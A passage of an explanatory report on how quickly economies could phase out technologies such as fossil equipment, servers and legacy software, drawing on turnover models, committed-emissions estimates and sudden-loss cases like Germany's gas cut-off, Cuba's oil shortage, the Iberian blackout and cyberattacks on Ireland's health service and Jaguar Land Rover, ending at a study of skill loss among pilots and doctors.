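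The fall in fossil use per unit of economic output is ambiguous for a similar reason. If a factory insulates its furnace and makes the same goods with half the gas, it needs less gas to keep running during a shortage. But each remaining unit of gas supports twice as much production, so losing one could reduce output more than before. To tell whether the factory has become less dependent, one would need to know what it could use instead and how soon it could switch. The speed of switching depends partly on how long equipment such as power plants and vehicles lasts.

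## Engineering models of how fast equipment can be replaced

A country can give up petrol cars without scrapping any by banning the sale of new ones and waiting for those on the road to wear out. Engineers estimate how long this would take from the age of the equipment in service and the age at which owners usually get rid of it. Their models assume that an alternative is already on sale, so they estimate only the delay after that point.

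### How long equipment lasts

Some published lifetimes count the years until owners scrap a machine. Others come from company accounts and count the years over which the owner chose to spread the machine's cost (depreciation), though the owner may keep the machine for longer.

Power plants have some of the best records of how long equipment lasts. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, compiled a database of the world's generating units and found that retired coal units had run for 35.9 years on average. That average probably understates how long coal units last, because it leaves out old plants that are still running. In 2018 the average operating American coal plant was already 39.6 years old.

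Axios' *One barrier to electric cars* (2022) puts the average life of American combustion cars at 16 years. The IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2020* (2020) covers the widest range of equipment but gives only approximate figures. Fortune (2026) gives the accounting life of steel mills. Amazon writes off its servers over five or six years, according to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its annual report for 2025. Meta writes off most of its servers over 5.5 years, according to filings quoted by Hudson Labs, a financial research firm.

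| Equipment | Typical life | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | A few years | IEA range for office equipment such as computers, which phones resemble |
| Servers | 5 to 6 years | Company accounts |
| Cars | 16 years | American average, from Axios |
| Heating systems and industrial boilers | 10 to 20 years | IEA range |
| Power plants | 34 to 37 years | Average age at retirement, from Tong and colleagues |
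| Steelworks | 40 to 45 years | Accounting life, from Fortune |
| Buildings, railways and pipelines | Several more decades for most of those now in use | IEA estimate |

Experts disagree about some of these figures. Tong and colleagues assume 40 years for industrial boilers, at least twice the IEA's range.

### The simplest turnover model

Suppose that a country always has the same number of cars and that each lasts exactly L years. Owners then replace 1/L of the fleet every year. If all new sales switched to electric cars today, the last petrol car would disappear L years from now.

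Sales usually shift gradually. Let the electric share of new sales rise steadily from zero to 100% over T years, where T is shorter than L. Half of the cars sold during those years are petrol cars, and all the older ones are. When the last petrol car leaves the showroom, the petrol share of the fleet is therefore:

1 − T/(2L)

With L = 15 and T = 10, this comes to two-thirds. Most drivers are still buying petrol in year 10, even though sales of new petrol cars have ended. The last petrol car retires in year 25 (T + L). If power plants last 40 years and orders shift over the same ten years, 87.5% of the stock is still old in year 10 and the last old plant closes in year 50.

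Real cars do not all last equally long. The table compares a fixed life of 15 years with two other patterns that have the same average. In the first, lives are spread evenly between 10 and 20 years. In the second, every car has the same chance of being scrapped in any year, whatever its age.

| Year | Petrol share, fixed life | Petrol share, lives of 10 to 20 years | Petrol share, same risk at every age |
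|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 67% | 67% | 73% |
| 15 | 33% | 35% | 52% |
| 20 | 8% | 11% | 37% |
| 25 | 0% | 1.4% | 27% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 19% |

The three columns hardly differ for the first ten years and then separate, so variation in lifetimes matters most for residual use. In the United States, for example, if every car had lasted exactly 15 years, the last ones built before catalytic converters would have been off the road by about 1990, but a few vehicles still needed leaded petrol in 1996. The last column is too pessimistic for cars, because old cars break down more often than new ones, but it may suit equipment that owners keep repairing.

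Exporting used cars removes them from a country's own fleet, but they continue to pollute elsewhere. The IEA notes that households in rich countries may replace their cars every five to ten years, but the cars can have long "second lives" elsewhere. If owners in the example export every car at age 10 and it runs for ten more years abroad, the exporting country is free of petrol cars in year 20. The importing country, which had no say in the policy, still has some of those cars on its roads until year 30.

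Fleet growth reduces the petrol share but increases the number of petrol cars. If the fleet grows by 3% a year and L is still 15, petrol cars make up 62% of it in year 10, compared with 67% in a constant fleet. But the number of petrol cars is 84% of what it was at the start, rather than 67%. It rises for more than three years after the shift begins, because new petrol cars outnumber the ones being scrapped.

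More detailed models give similar delays. Ritchie, in *How fast could your country's cars go electric?*, tracks each year's sales separately and finds that the fleet lags sales by a decade or more. Naumov, Keith and Sterman (2022), in *Accelerating vehicle fleet turnover to achieve sustainable mobility goals*, conclude that replacing the fleet would take decades even if electric cars' share of sales rose sharply.

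A ten-year shift in sales is also optimistic for a technology that is not yet established. According to the IEA, new energy technologies have taken two to three decades to go from first commercial sale to a market share of 2.5% to 3%. The turnover model covers only the period after that.

### Committed emissions

Climate researchers use the same reasoning to estimate "committed emissions", the total carbon dioxide that the world's existing equipment will release before it wears out. They multiply each machine's annual emissions by its remaining years of life and add up the results. Assuming coal plants last 40 years, a Chinese plant of average age in 2018 (11 years) had 29 years left, while an American plant of average age had less than one. If both emitted 3 million tonnes a year, the Chinese plant would emit another 87 million tonnes and the American plant about 1 million.

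*Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (Davis, Caldeira and Matthews, 2010) made the first broad estimate of committed emissions, putting them at 496 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 to 701 billion. Tong and colleagues used more detailed data for 2018 and estimated 658 billion tonnes. They assumed that power plants and industrial boilers last 40 years, that cars last 15, and that all of them run for the same hours as in the past.

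Lifetimes affect the total as much as annual emissions do. Industry and road transport each released about 6 billion tonnes in 2018, but industry's commitment is 162 billion tonnes, compared with 64 billion for all transport, because vehicles last only about a third as long as industrial equipment.

The estimate of 658 billion tonnes has a range of 226 to 1,479 billion. The low figure assumes that power plants and factories close after 20 years and run at a fifth of their capacity, while the high figure assumes that they last 60 years and run at four-fifths. Tong and colleagues doubt that owners could recover their investment under the low assumptions. The commitment is therefore a forecast of owners' choices, which could change.

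The IEA's later estimate is higher, at nearly 750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2070. It includes emissions from plants under construction in 2019 and from industrial processes, such as cement making, that release carbon dioxide without burning fuel. The IEA also estimates that existing coal plants would still emit almost 70% of their current amount in 2050 unless owners closed or altered them early.

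All these estimates assume that nobody builds or buys any more fossil equipment, which Tong and colleagues make clear they don't consider realistic. Power Technology, a trade publication, reports an earlier calculation that the power plants built in 2012 would emit 19 billion tonnes over about 40 years. All the world's power plants emitted 14 billion tonnes that year, so the emissions still to come from existing plants rose by 5 billion tonnes. A stock of equipment ages out only if purchases stop, and they have not stopped. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) projected record fossil emissions of 38.1 billion tonnes for 2025.

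### Closing plants early

Early closure reduces the commitment by an amount that a simple formula can approximate. Suppose that plants' ages are evenly spread from zero to L, and that owners decide to close every plant at a younger age, M. Plants already older than M close at once, and the others run for M/2 more years on average. If e is annual emissions today, the commitment falls from e·L/2 to:

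e·M²/(2L)

Power and industry together emitted about 21 billion tonnes in 2018. By this formula, closing plants after 35 years instead of 40 would avoid about 100 billion tonnes of emissions, at the top of the 70 to 100 billion range that Tong and colleagues found for a five-year change. Closing them after 25 years would avoid about 260 billion and reduce the total for all equipment to roughly 400 billion.

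In 2018 the world could emit another 420 to 580 billion tonnes of CO2 and still have a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. *'Committed' CO2 emissions jeopardize international climate goals, UCI-led study finds* (Bell, 2019) reports that staying within this limit would require plants to retire after 25 years, about 15 years early. By 2025, according to Future Earth, only 170 billion tonnes remained.

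Owners could also keep their plants and run them less. Tong and colleagues calculate that lowering average use from 55% to 46% of capacity would cut emissions about as much as closing plants five years early. As with today's backup plants, however, this would reduce emissions far more than it would reduce dependence.

The usual measure of what early closure costs is the value that the owner has not yet written off. If value declines by the same amount each year, it is:

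V = C × [(1 − R)(1 − a/L) + R]

C is the original cost, a is the plant's age and R is the share of that cost the owner can recover as scrap, which Tong and colleagues set at 5%. A plant that cost $1 billion and closes at age 25 instead of 40 is still worth $406 million in the accounts. Scrap brings in $50 million, so the loss is $356 million. If the plant would have emitted 3 million tonnes a year, closing it 15 years early avoids 45 million tonnes at a cost of about $8 a tonne.

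This is close to the average for the real stock. Tong and colleagues value the world's fossil-burning power and industrial equipment at about $5 trillion and estimate its committed emissions at 519 billion tonnes, or roughly $10 a tonne. Transport equipment makes up about two-thirds of the $22 trillion total value but less than a tenth of the emissions, so its value per tonne is over $200. On this measure, closing coal plants early is far cheaper per tonne than scrapping cars.

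Actual plants can have more book value left than their age suggests. The Wisconsin utility WEPCO planned to close its 640-megawatt Oak Creek coal plant at the end of 2025, 17 years early and with $645 million still on the books, according to RMI, a research group that favours clean energy. Utility Dive explains that such sums arise partly because each upgrade, such as a pollution scrubber, gets its own depreciation schedule and extends the plant's expected life. Installing a scrubber may therefore make an old plant harder to close.

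In the United States, customers often bear the loss. The consultancy Brattle reports that utilities recovered more than $5 billion of such costs over a decade, through methods such as collecting the money from customers sooner or borrowing against customers' future bills.

Book value mainly indicates how hard a plant's owner will resist early closure. It is a poor measure of what society loses, because the owner has already spent the money whether the plant closes or not. Society's loss depends on how the cost of running the old plant compares with the full cost of building and running a new one. If the old plant's power costs $30 a megawatt-hour and a new source costs $50, closing the old plant early loses society $20 on each megawatt-hour until the date it would have closed anyway. If the new source costs $25, society gains, even though the owner still records a large loss.

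Governments can also delay closures. According to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), operators of several American coal plants postponed their retirement from 2025 to 2026. Emergency orders to keep plants open last up to 90 days but can be reissued, as they were for the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan.

### Why networks outlast machines

The turnover model treats each machine as independent, but a gas boiler needs a pipe in the street. Suppose boilers last 15 years and the pipe lasts 60. When a household's boiler fails, the pipe outside still works, so another gas boiler is the easy choice. When the pipe wears out, the boilers on the street have about half their lives left on average, so the gas company has good reason to replace the pipe. Because the pipe and the boilers never all wear out at the same time, the gas system can keep running after every original part has been replaced.

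New systems face the opposite problem. Petrol cars and petrol stations both already exist, but the IEA asks why anyone would develop hydrogen cars without a network to distribute hydrogen, or build the network before there were any cars.

A shared network can also collapse faster than the model predicts. If a gas network costs $1 million a year to maintain and 2,000 households share the bill, each pays $500. Once 1,500 have switched to electric heating, the other 500 must pay $2,000 each, which gives them a strong reason to leave too. The last users may be tenants who can't choose their own heating, so governments may subsidise the network to protect them and keep it open for longer.

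The connection between two parts can last longer still, because it is only an agreement about how they fit. A country can replace every plug and socket over fifty years without changing their shape. Software has similar connections, called interfaces, which specify the format of the data one program passes to another. A company can rewrite a program completely, but if forty other programs rely on its output, the company must either keep that output the same or change all forty.

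### Computing and AI

AI hardware is at the short end of the range. If every server lasted six years and all purchases stopped today, the last one would retire in 2032, though neither condition is likely to hold.

In February 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast a combined capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Each company expected to spend about as much as in the previous three years combined, or more. If they do, about half of what they bought over the four years will be less than a year old at the end of 2026, though this includes buildings as well as servers.

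The lifetime is also uncertain. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year. Meta lengthened its estimate that year, from a range of four to five years. According to Fortune, the investment analyst Brightman argues that the true lives of AI chips are much shorter than those used in company accounts, because a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its costs.

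That argument depends on better chips arriving. If a government stopped all sales of new AI chips, nothing would make the existing ones obsolete, and their owners would have good reason to run them until they failed. Chips running heavy workloads around the clock may fail sooner than office computers, but FedScoop reports that some hardware in the US government's old computer systems is more than two decades old. Five or six years is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often companies choose to replace servers, but AI could probably run for longer than that without new ones.

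Data-centre buildings last longer than the machines inside them. The credit-rating report *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) finds that American data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but that AI companies now sign shorter ones that match the life of the hardware and include options to renew. A company can also use a data centre for other kinds of computing, so an empty one would not tie it to AI the way a pipeline ties its owner to gas.

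Software does not wear out, so the turnover model has no value for L. A car eventually fails and its owner has to choose again, but a program can run indefinitely if someone moves it to new machines. The best-measured example is the US government's old software. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) examined 11 critical systems between 23 and 60 years old. Two of them, Treasury systems aged 59 and 51, run on assembly code and COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960 whose programs fewer and fewer people know how to maintain.

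These are extreme cases, since GAO chose them from 69 systems that agencies had nominated as most in need of replacement. They are still useful evidence because the government wanted to replace such systems and mostly failed. By February 2025, agencies had replaced three of the ten that GAO singled out in June 2019. At that rate, half of the ten would still be running after about 11 years, though three replacements are too few for a reliable estimate.

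A system is harder to replace when many processes depend on it. *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, by the American taxpayers' group NTU, quotes GAO's description of a taxpayer database whose output many tax processes use directly or indirectly. Failed attempts also take years. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records. It abandoned the first three attempts and paused the fourth in 2023, after installing the new system at only five medical centres.

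Nobody knows how much old software the government has. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in April 2026 would make every agency list its old systems and plan what to do with them, according to the IT contractor CGI (2026). A similar list for AI would have to cover private companies too.

These agencies were all only replacing one computer system with another, and they had no firm deadline, so a ban might have made them work faster. Unlike these agencies, most organisations that use AI reach it over the internet and do not hold a copy themselves. The developer could therefore cut them all off in an afternoon, but each would still have to rebuild the work it had organised around AI, or find another model and, in some regulated uses, wait for that model to be certified.

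## Natural experiments: sudden loss of fuel, electricity or computers

When Russia cut off Germany's gas in the summer of 2022, owners of gas boilers and furnaces could not wait for their equipment to wear out before adapting. Researchers call this a natural experiment: an event outside their control takes a technology, fuel or supplier away from many users at once, and researchers record what those users lose and how soon they adapt. Wars, accidents and criminals have caused most of the useful cases, and regulators have caused a few, such as Italy's month-long block on ChatGPT in 2023.

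After a sudden loss, researchers can observe how a society manages without a technology, which economic models have to estimate. They must instead estimate what would have happened without the loss. After Germany lost Russian gas, for example, they had to estimate how Germans would have lived through the winter with it. When a shock hits a whole country, there is no control group, so researchers compare the outcome with a forecast, earlier years or a country that escaped the shock. Much of the dispute over the results is about which comparison to use.

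### Germany's loss of Russian gas

Before the war in Ukraine, Germany bought more than half of its gas from Russia. Most of it came by pipeline, and the country had no terminal for unloading liquefied gas from ships. In March 2022 Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, in *What if?*, forecast that stopping all Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5% to 3% in the short run. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its whole economy. The Chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models, and Germany went on buying Russian gas.

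The two sides disagreed mainly about substitution. If industry could not replace any gas, a 20% cut in supply would reduce output by 20%. But gas was only about 1% of national spending, and with an elasticity of substitution of just 0.05, the same cut would reduce output by 2.7%. Engineers who said their furnaces could run only on gas were often right, but a country has other ways to adapt. If a local glassworks closes, for example, a bottling company can buy glass from abroad.

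Russia reduced the flow of gas through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) reviewed what happened next in *The Power of Substitution*. Two of the three had worked on the original forecast, so they were partly assessing their own work. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Extra gas from other countries, chiefly Norway, equalled 33% of usual consumption, and users cut their consumption by 20%. Together these exceed the loss because Germany also put extra gas into storage.

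Industry used 26% less gas than in earlier years, while households and small businesses used 17% less. Power stations saved only 2%, because French nuclear plants were producing less than usual and a drought had reduced hydropower. Some of the industrial saving came from switching fuels, including at a glassworks that converted its furnace from gas to oil, and some came from moving production abroad. BASF made less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to produce, at its main German site and brought it in from other countries and from its own plants elsewhere.

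Germany's GDP fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Output in energy-intensive industries dropped by almost 20%, but the rest of industry declined only slightly, so the feared chain reaction from chemicals and glass to other industries did not occur in that period. Mild weather helped less than many people thought. Moll and colleagues attribute 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours that the country saved in 2022 to warmer temperatures.

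In *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?*, Krebs and Weber (2024), the harshest critics of this account, object that GDP in 2022 proves little unless one knows what it would have been without the crisis. Krebs had himself produced one of the 12% forecasts. Economists had expected a strong recovery as the last Covid restrictions ended, and it never came. Output over the year after spring 2022 was 4.1% below what five German research institutes had forecast that spring. On the same measure, the shortfall was 2.5% in the Covid crisis and 5.8% in the financial crisis.

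They are right that a flat line can hide a loss. But they attribute everything that went worse than the institutes expected to the energy crisis, including any over-optimism about the recovery, and they count the central bank's response as part of the damage. Even so, their figure is about a third of the most pessimistic forecasts, though it is above the top of Bachmann and colleagues' range.

GDP also doesn't include part of what Germans paid. The country's bill for net energy imports rose from €70 billion to €137 billion in 2022, a direct loss of about 2% of national income. Replacing the gas kept factories open, but real wages fell by 4% that year, the largest drop since records began in 1950.

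Net gas imports rose by 0.7% in 2022 because exports fell even more than imports did. Krebs and Weber also argue that this was due more to the government, which bought gas at any price, than to firms responding to the market. In September the government announced a relief package of up to €200 billion, although it later spent much less. The recorded loss from the gas cut-off therefore occurred with large public support, and would probably have been greater without it.

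The support preserved the incentive to save gas. If a household used to burn 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and now faced a price of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the state paid the difference between that price and 12 cents on 80% of its past use. This came to €1,040, however much the household burned that year, so each kilowatt-hour it saved still cut its bill by the full 25 cents. Under a price cap of 12 cents, each kilowatt-hour saved would have cut the bill by only 12 cents. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that good policy was key, because the forecasts had assumed that prices would keep giving people a reason to save.

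It is less certain that Germany could have coped with an immediate cut-off in April 2022. It imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August and ended the winter with 160 in storage. Moll and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second and conclude that its stores would still have been a quarter full. This assumes that other suppliers would have sent just as much gas. They concede that an earlier stop would probably have raised prices and economic costs, though it would also have led people to save more gas.

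German industry's losses look worse over four years than they did after the first winter. Energy-intensive industries produced 15.2% less in March 2026 than in February 2022, and industry as a whole produced 9.5% less, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall*. If energy-intensive firms still make up about 16% of production, as they did in 2015, output in the rest of industry has fallen by roughly 8%. The effects of expensive energy may have spread slowly to other firms after all, but Chinese competition and weak demand also hurt German carmakers and machine builders in those years. Energy-intensive industries have lost about 53,200 jobs, or 6.3% of the total, according to Bernama's *Soaring Energy Costs Weighing On Germany's Energy-Intensive Industries* (2026).

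The conflict in Iran and the Middle East has since given Germany another energy shock. Destatis' *Producer prices in March 2026* (2026) records a 2.5% monthly rise in producer prices, the largest since August 2022, and attributes it mainly to energy. This price increase does not yet show what anyone has had to give up.

Germany mostly switched from one gas supplier to another. It learned that it depended on Russia less than industry had claimed. The only direct evidence of how much it depends on gas itself is that it did without a fifth of its usual consumption for nine months.

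### Cuba without Soviet oil

Until 1990 the Soviet Union sold Cuba oil on easy terms and bought its sugar at well above the world price. Both arrangements ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, and Cuba could not afford another supplier. *The Greening of the Revolution* (Rosset and Benjamin, 1994) estimates that oil imports initially fell by about half and fertiliser imports by more than three-quarters. Cuba's GDP fell by about 35% between 1989 and 1993.

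Buses stopped running and power cuts lasted for much of the day. The government imported and built more than a million bicycles. Tractors stood idle for lack of fuel and parts, and the number of working oxen more than doubled over the decade. Cuba still had older farmers who knew how to train them, and they taught the others. Farmers replaced some of the missing fertiliser with compost and some of the pesticide with insects and fungi that attack pests. People in Havana planted vegetables on vacant lots. In 1993 the state split most of its large, machinery-dependent farms into smaller cooperatives.

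None of this made up for the lost oil. Manuel Franco and colleagues (2007) estimate that the average Cuban's food intake fell from 2,899 calories a day to 1,863. About 50,000 people had damage to their eyesight or nerves between 1991 and 1993, which doctors linked mainly to poor diet, and the epidemic faded after the government handed out vitamins. Franco and colleagues also found that the share of adults who were physically active rose from 30% to 67%, that obesity halved, and that deaths from diabetes and heart disease later fell. These gains, which admirers of Cuba's adjustment often cite, came from hunger and from walking to work, neither of which most Cubans would have chosen.

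Cuba's losses had several causes, though they are often attributed to oil alone. The country lost about three-quarters of all its imports by value, including much of its animal feed and grain, and the United States tightened its embargo in 1992. No statistical method can determine how much of the 35% fall in output came from the loss of diesel, wheat or customers for sugar. North Korea lost its cheap Soviet oil at about the same time and went through a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people or more, so the same kind of shock can have very different results. The two countries also differed in land, climate and government policy.

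Cuba is still the best modern case of a whole country living for years with far less oil than it was used to. It adapted, but at a much lower standard of living, and it went back to oil as soon as it could, when Venezuela began supplying it on favourable terms in 2000. According to official figures, the economy regained its 1990 size only around the mid-2000s. Some of the urban gardens and ox teams remained, mainly where fuel was still scarce.

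### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The collapse took about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 megawatts of load in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Around 60 million people were affected, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, blames a combination of causes, including poor voltage control and the rapid disconnection of Spanish generators.

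Services failed roughly in the order their backup ran out. Trains, metros and traffic lights had almost no backup and stopped at once. Woodward (2026), in *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on*, describes chaos on the roads and shoppers filling their trolleys in half-dark supermarkets. Airlines grounded planes, many shops closed and Spain's refineries shut down (Offshore Technology, 2025). Phone masts had batteries, so many people could make calls at first but lost their signal during the afternoon. Hospitals had diesel generators and kept emergency care going, but suspended routine operations.

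Grid operators also needed electricity to restart the grid, because a large power station cannot start without power for its own pumps and controls. In a process called a black start, engineers begin with plants that can start alone, often hydroelectric dams, and build small islands of supply around them. Some of the first attempts failed. According to Power Peak Digest, Spain had eight such islands by 15:30, which allowed it to reconnect part of its grid with the rest of Europe. Portugal's grid was complete again at 00:22, after about 12 hours, and Spain's at 04:00, after about 16. Many homes had power well before then, as just over half of Spain's supply was back by 23:00.

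The official count of deaths in Spain was seven. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* reports that three of them were from one family in a small town in Galicia. The oldest relied on a ventilator, and the family turned to a petrol generator, whose fumes apparently killed them. Statistical estimates are much higher. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, compared deaths in Spain over three days with the number that the national monitoring system expected. They found 147 more, but the margin of error runs from 35 fewer to 330 more, so the total alone does not establish that the blackout killed anyone beyond those already counted. The result is firmer for people aged 65 to 84, who had 94 extra deaths (range 63 to 125).

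*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, which covers more than one country, estimates about 160 deaths beyond the seven. Most appeared in the records one or two days after the blackout. Either doctors registered them late, or people died from delayed care and interrupted treatment after power returned. Death certificates for people who died this way would rarely mention the blackout.

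Spain's main employers' federation put the economic cost at €1.6 billion. The investment bank RBC gave a range of €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion, and the top of that range is about what Spain produces in a day. Both were quick estimates. Even the lower figure is large beside the price of the missing electricity. Suppose that Spain went without the equivalent of eight hours of its midday load:

Energy lost: 25.6 gigawatts × 8 hours ≈ 205 million kilowatt-hours

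Cost: €1.6 billion ÷ 205 million ≈ €7.80 per kilowatt-hour

Spanish households paid about 25 cents, so by this rough estimate the lost power was worth about thirty times its price. This is consistent with Hulten's theorem working poorly for large shocks, because a price measures only the value of the last unit.

### A health service and a carmaker without computers

The clearest case of a large organisation losing its computers is the 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health system. In March somebody at HSE opened an infected spreadsheet that had arrived by email. Criminals used the file to get into the network and spent eight weeks moving through it. On 14 May they set off ransomware, software that scrambles files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. HSE switched off all its computer systems across the country to stop the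 damage spreading.

Hospitals went back to paper. Staff wrote out requests for blood tests, and laboratories telephoned urgent results. Doctors often had to view scans on the machines that had taken them. Emergency departments stayed open, but everything took longer. Outpatient appointments fell by as much as 80% in some areas. The Rotunda, a Dublin maternity hospital, cancelled outpatient visits except for women at least 36 weeks pregnant. Several hospitals stopped radiotherapy, and the HSE sent urgent cancer patients to private clinics whose computers still worked.

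The attackers handed over the key without payment after six days. HSE still needed until 21 September, more than four months after the attack, to decrypt all its servers and restore about 99% of its applications. PwC, which reviewed the attack for HSE, thought some data would probably have been lost permanently without the key.

Paper worked as well as it did partly because Ireland had been slow to give it up. The country had no national electronic patient record, and most hospitals still kept paper charts. Staff lost the test results, scans and appointment lists, but in most wards they still had the notes. A hospital that had digitised all its charts ten years earlier would have had less to fall back on. Using paper also did not return hospitals to the conditions of 1970, when they had far fewer scanners and nobody expected instant results.

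A modern car factory has even less to fall back on. Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its computer systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. Its British plants, which normally made about 1,000 cars a day, made none for about five weeks, then restarted in stages from early October. The workers, robots and steel were all there, but the plants relied on computers to order parts from hundreds of suppliers and schedule their delivery to each point on the line, which nobody could do by telephone.

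The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates such attacks for insurers, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. British car output in September was 27% lower than a year earlier. Some suppliers sent workers home, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan so that the company could keep paying the firms that depended on it.

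### What took over

| Case | What users lost | For how long | What took over | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2022 | Russian gas | Permanently | Other gas; imports of gas-intensive goods; lower use | GDP 4.1% below forecast over a year, on the critics' estimate |
| Cuba, from 1990 | About half its oil imports, and most other trade | About a decade | Oxen, bicycles and hand labour; often nothing | GDP down 35%, food intake down 36% |
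| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | All grid electricity | 12 to 16 hours | Batteries and diesel generators; mostly nothing | At least €1.6 billion in Spain; roughly 150 excess deaths |
| Ireland, 2021 | Health-service computers | Four months to full recovery | Paper, telephones and private clinics | Up to 80% of outpatient appointments in some areas |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | The company's computers | Five weeks with no cars | Almost nothing | £1.9 billion |

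The size of the loss depended less on how much of a supply people had used than on whether they could replace it quickly. Germany lost over two-fifths of its gas supply, but hardly any firms outside a few industries had to stop, because gas from Norway was the same product and burned in the same boilers. Spain lost its electricity, which costs only a few per cent of GDP, and most of the economy stopped within minutes. Metros and card terminals could not run on anything else, and batteries and generators supplied only some users with small amounts of electricity.

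Computing falls between the two because the effect of losing it depends on the task. A nurse can write down a blood pressure, but no one can schedule a car plant by hand fast enough to keep it running at its designed speed. If an organisation uses computers to do an old job faster, people can go back to the old way and lose time, but if it designed the job around computers, there may be no old way to go back to. A company that replaced its whole claims department with AI would be closer to the car plant's position.

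### How far a short loss can be extrapolated

A year without electricity would cost Spain far more than 365 times the cost of one day. Spain's employers put the cost of one day at €1.6 billion, which would make a year's cost €584 billion, or a little over a third of GDP. But in a one-day blackout, shoppers who couldn't pay because the tills were down went back the next day, freezers stayed cold overnight, water tanks were full and hospital generators had fuel. After a week, these buffers would have been gone and most workplaces would have been producing nothing.

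Blackouts, however, overstate the disruption from withdrawing a technology over decades, because they give users no time to adapt. With ten years' notice, Spanish railways could have bought diesel trains and shops could have kept mechanical tills. The German glassworks that changed fuel illustrates the start of that kind of adjustment.

People also respond differently to a loss they expect to be temporary. Banks, suppliers and employees put up with a bad month if they believe normal business will resume. Jaguar Land Rover's lenders would have been less patient with a permanent loss of computing, and Germans who wore jumpers indoors for one winter might not have done it for ten. Expecting a recovery also discourages people from adapting. No hospital rebuilds its filing system for an outage it expects to end in weeks, so these cases provide little evidence of how well people would manage a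 loss they knew was permanent. Cuba is the exception, but its evidence is the hardest to attribute to one cause.

All five shocks were also local, so help could come from unaffected places. Norway had gas to sell, and Spain's grid could draw power from neighbouring countries. Irish patients went to clinics with working computers. Cuba eventually got oil from Venezuela. If every country gave up electricity or computing at the same time, there would be no unaffected country to provide help.

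## Experiments and field studies on skills lost to automation

Cuban farmers could go back to oxen in the 1990s because some older farmers still knew how to train the animals. If the oil had stopped thirty years later, most of those older farmers would have been dead. A society can lose a skill in three ways: people who have it can let it fade, newcomers who start work after a machine has taken over may never learn it, and institutions can lose the teachers, manuals and tools needed to teach it again.

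These losses take different amounts of time to repair. A pilot whose skills have faded needs practice, while one who never learned them needs a full course. If nobody is left to teach the course, somebody must first rebuild it. Most experiments study either how skills fade or what beginners learn over a few lessons, because researchers can measure these fairly quickly.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

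Airline pilots worked with automation long before doctors or students did. Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had trained to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, but only two said they still practised doing so.

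The 16 pilots could still handle the aircraft well. While descending towards the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 1 of 48 occasions with the autopilot on, and on 5 of 48 without the autopilot or flight director. The difference may be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate decline in skill.

The pilots had more trouble with tasks that required thought. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. They missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns crews about faulty instruments, then introduced three faults, and the pilots had trouble recognising these failures too.

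The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the decline from what pilots learn in training. But an earlier experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and then retested them. Their control of the aircraft had barely declined, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position had become much worse. Casner's pilots, by contrast, flew regularly and were supposed to check the computer's work.

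Some pilots may not have checked the automation closely. When asked about every two minutes what they were thinking about, they reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time with both it and the flight director off. How often a pilot's mind wandered was also associated with performance on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues therefore suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively supervise the automation. If so, a job in which people check a machine's work should preserve more skill than one in which they only approve it.

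### Doctors who use AI on some days

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In late 2021 four Polish clinics installed a system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and they used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was installed with those done without it in the three months after.

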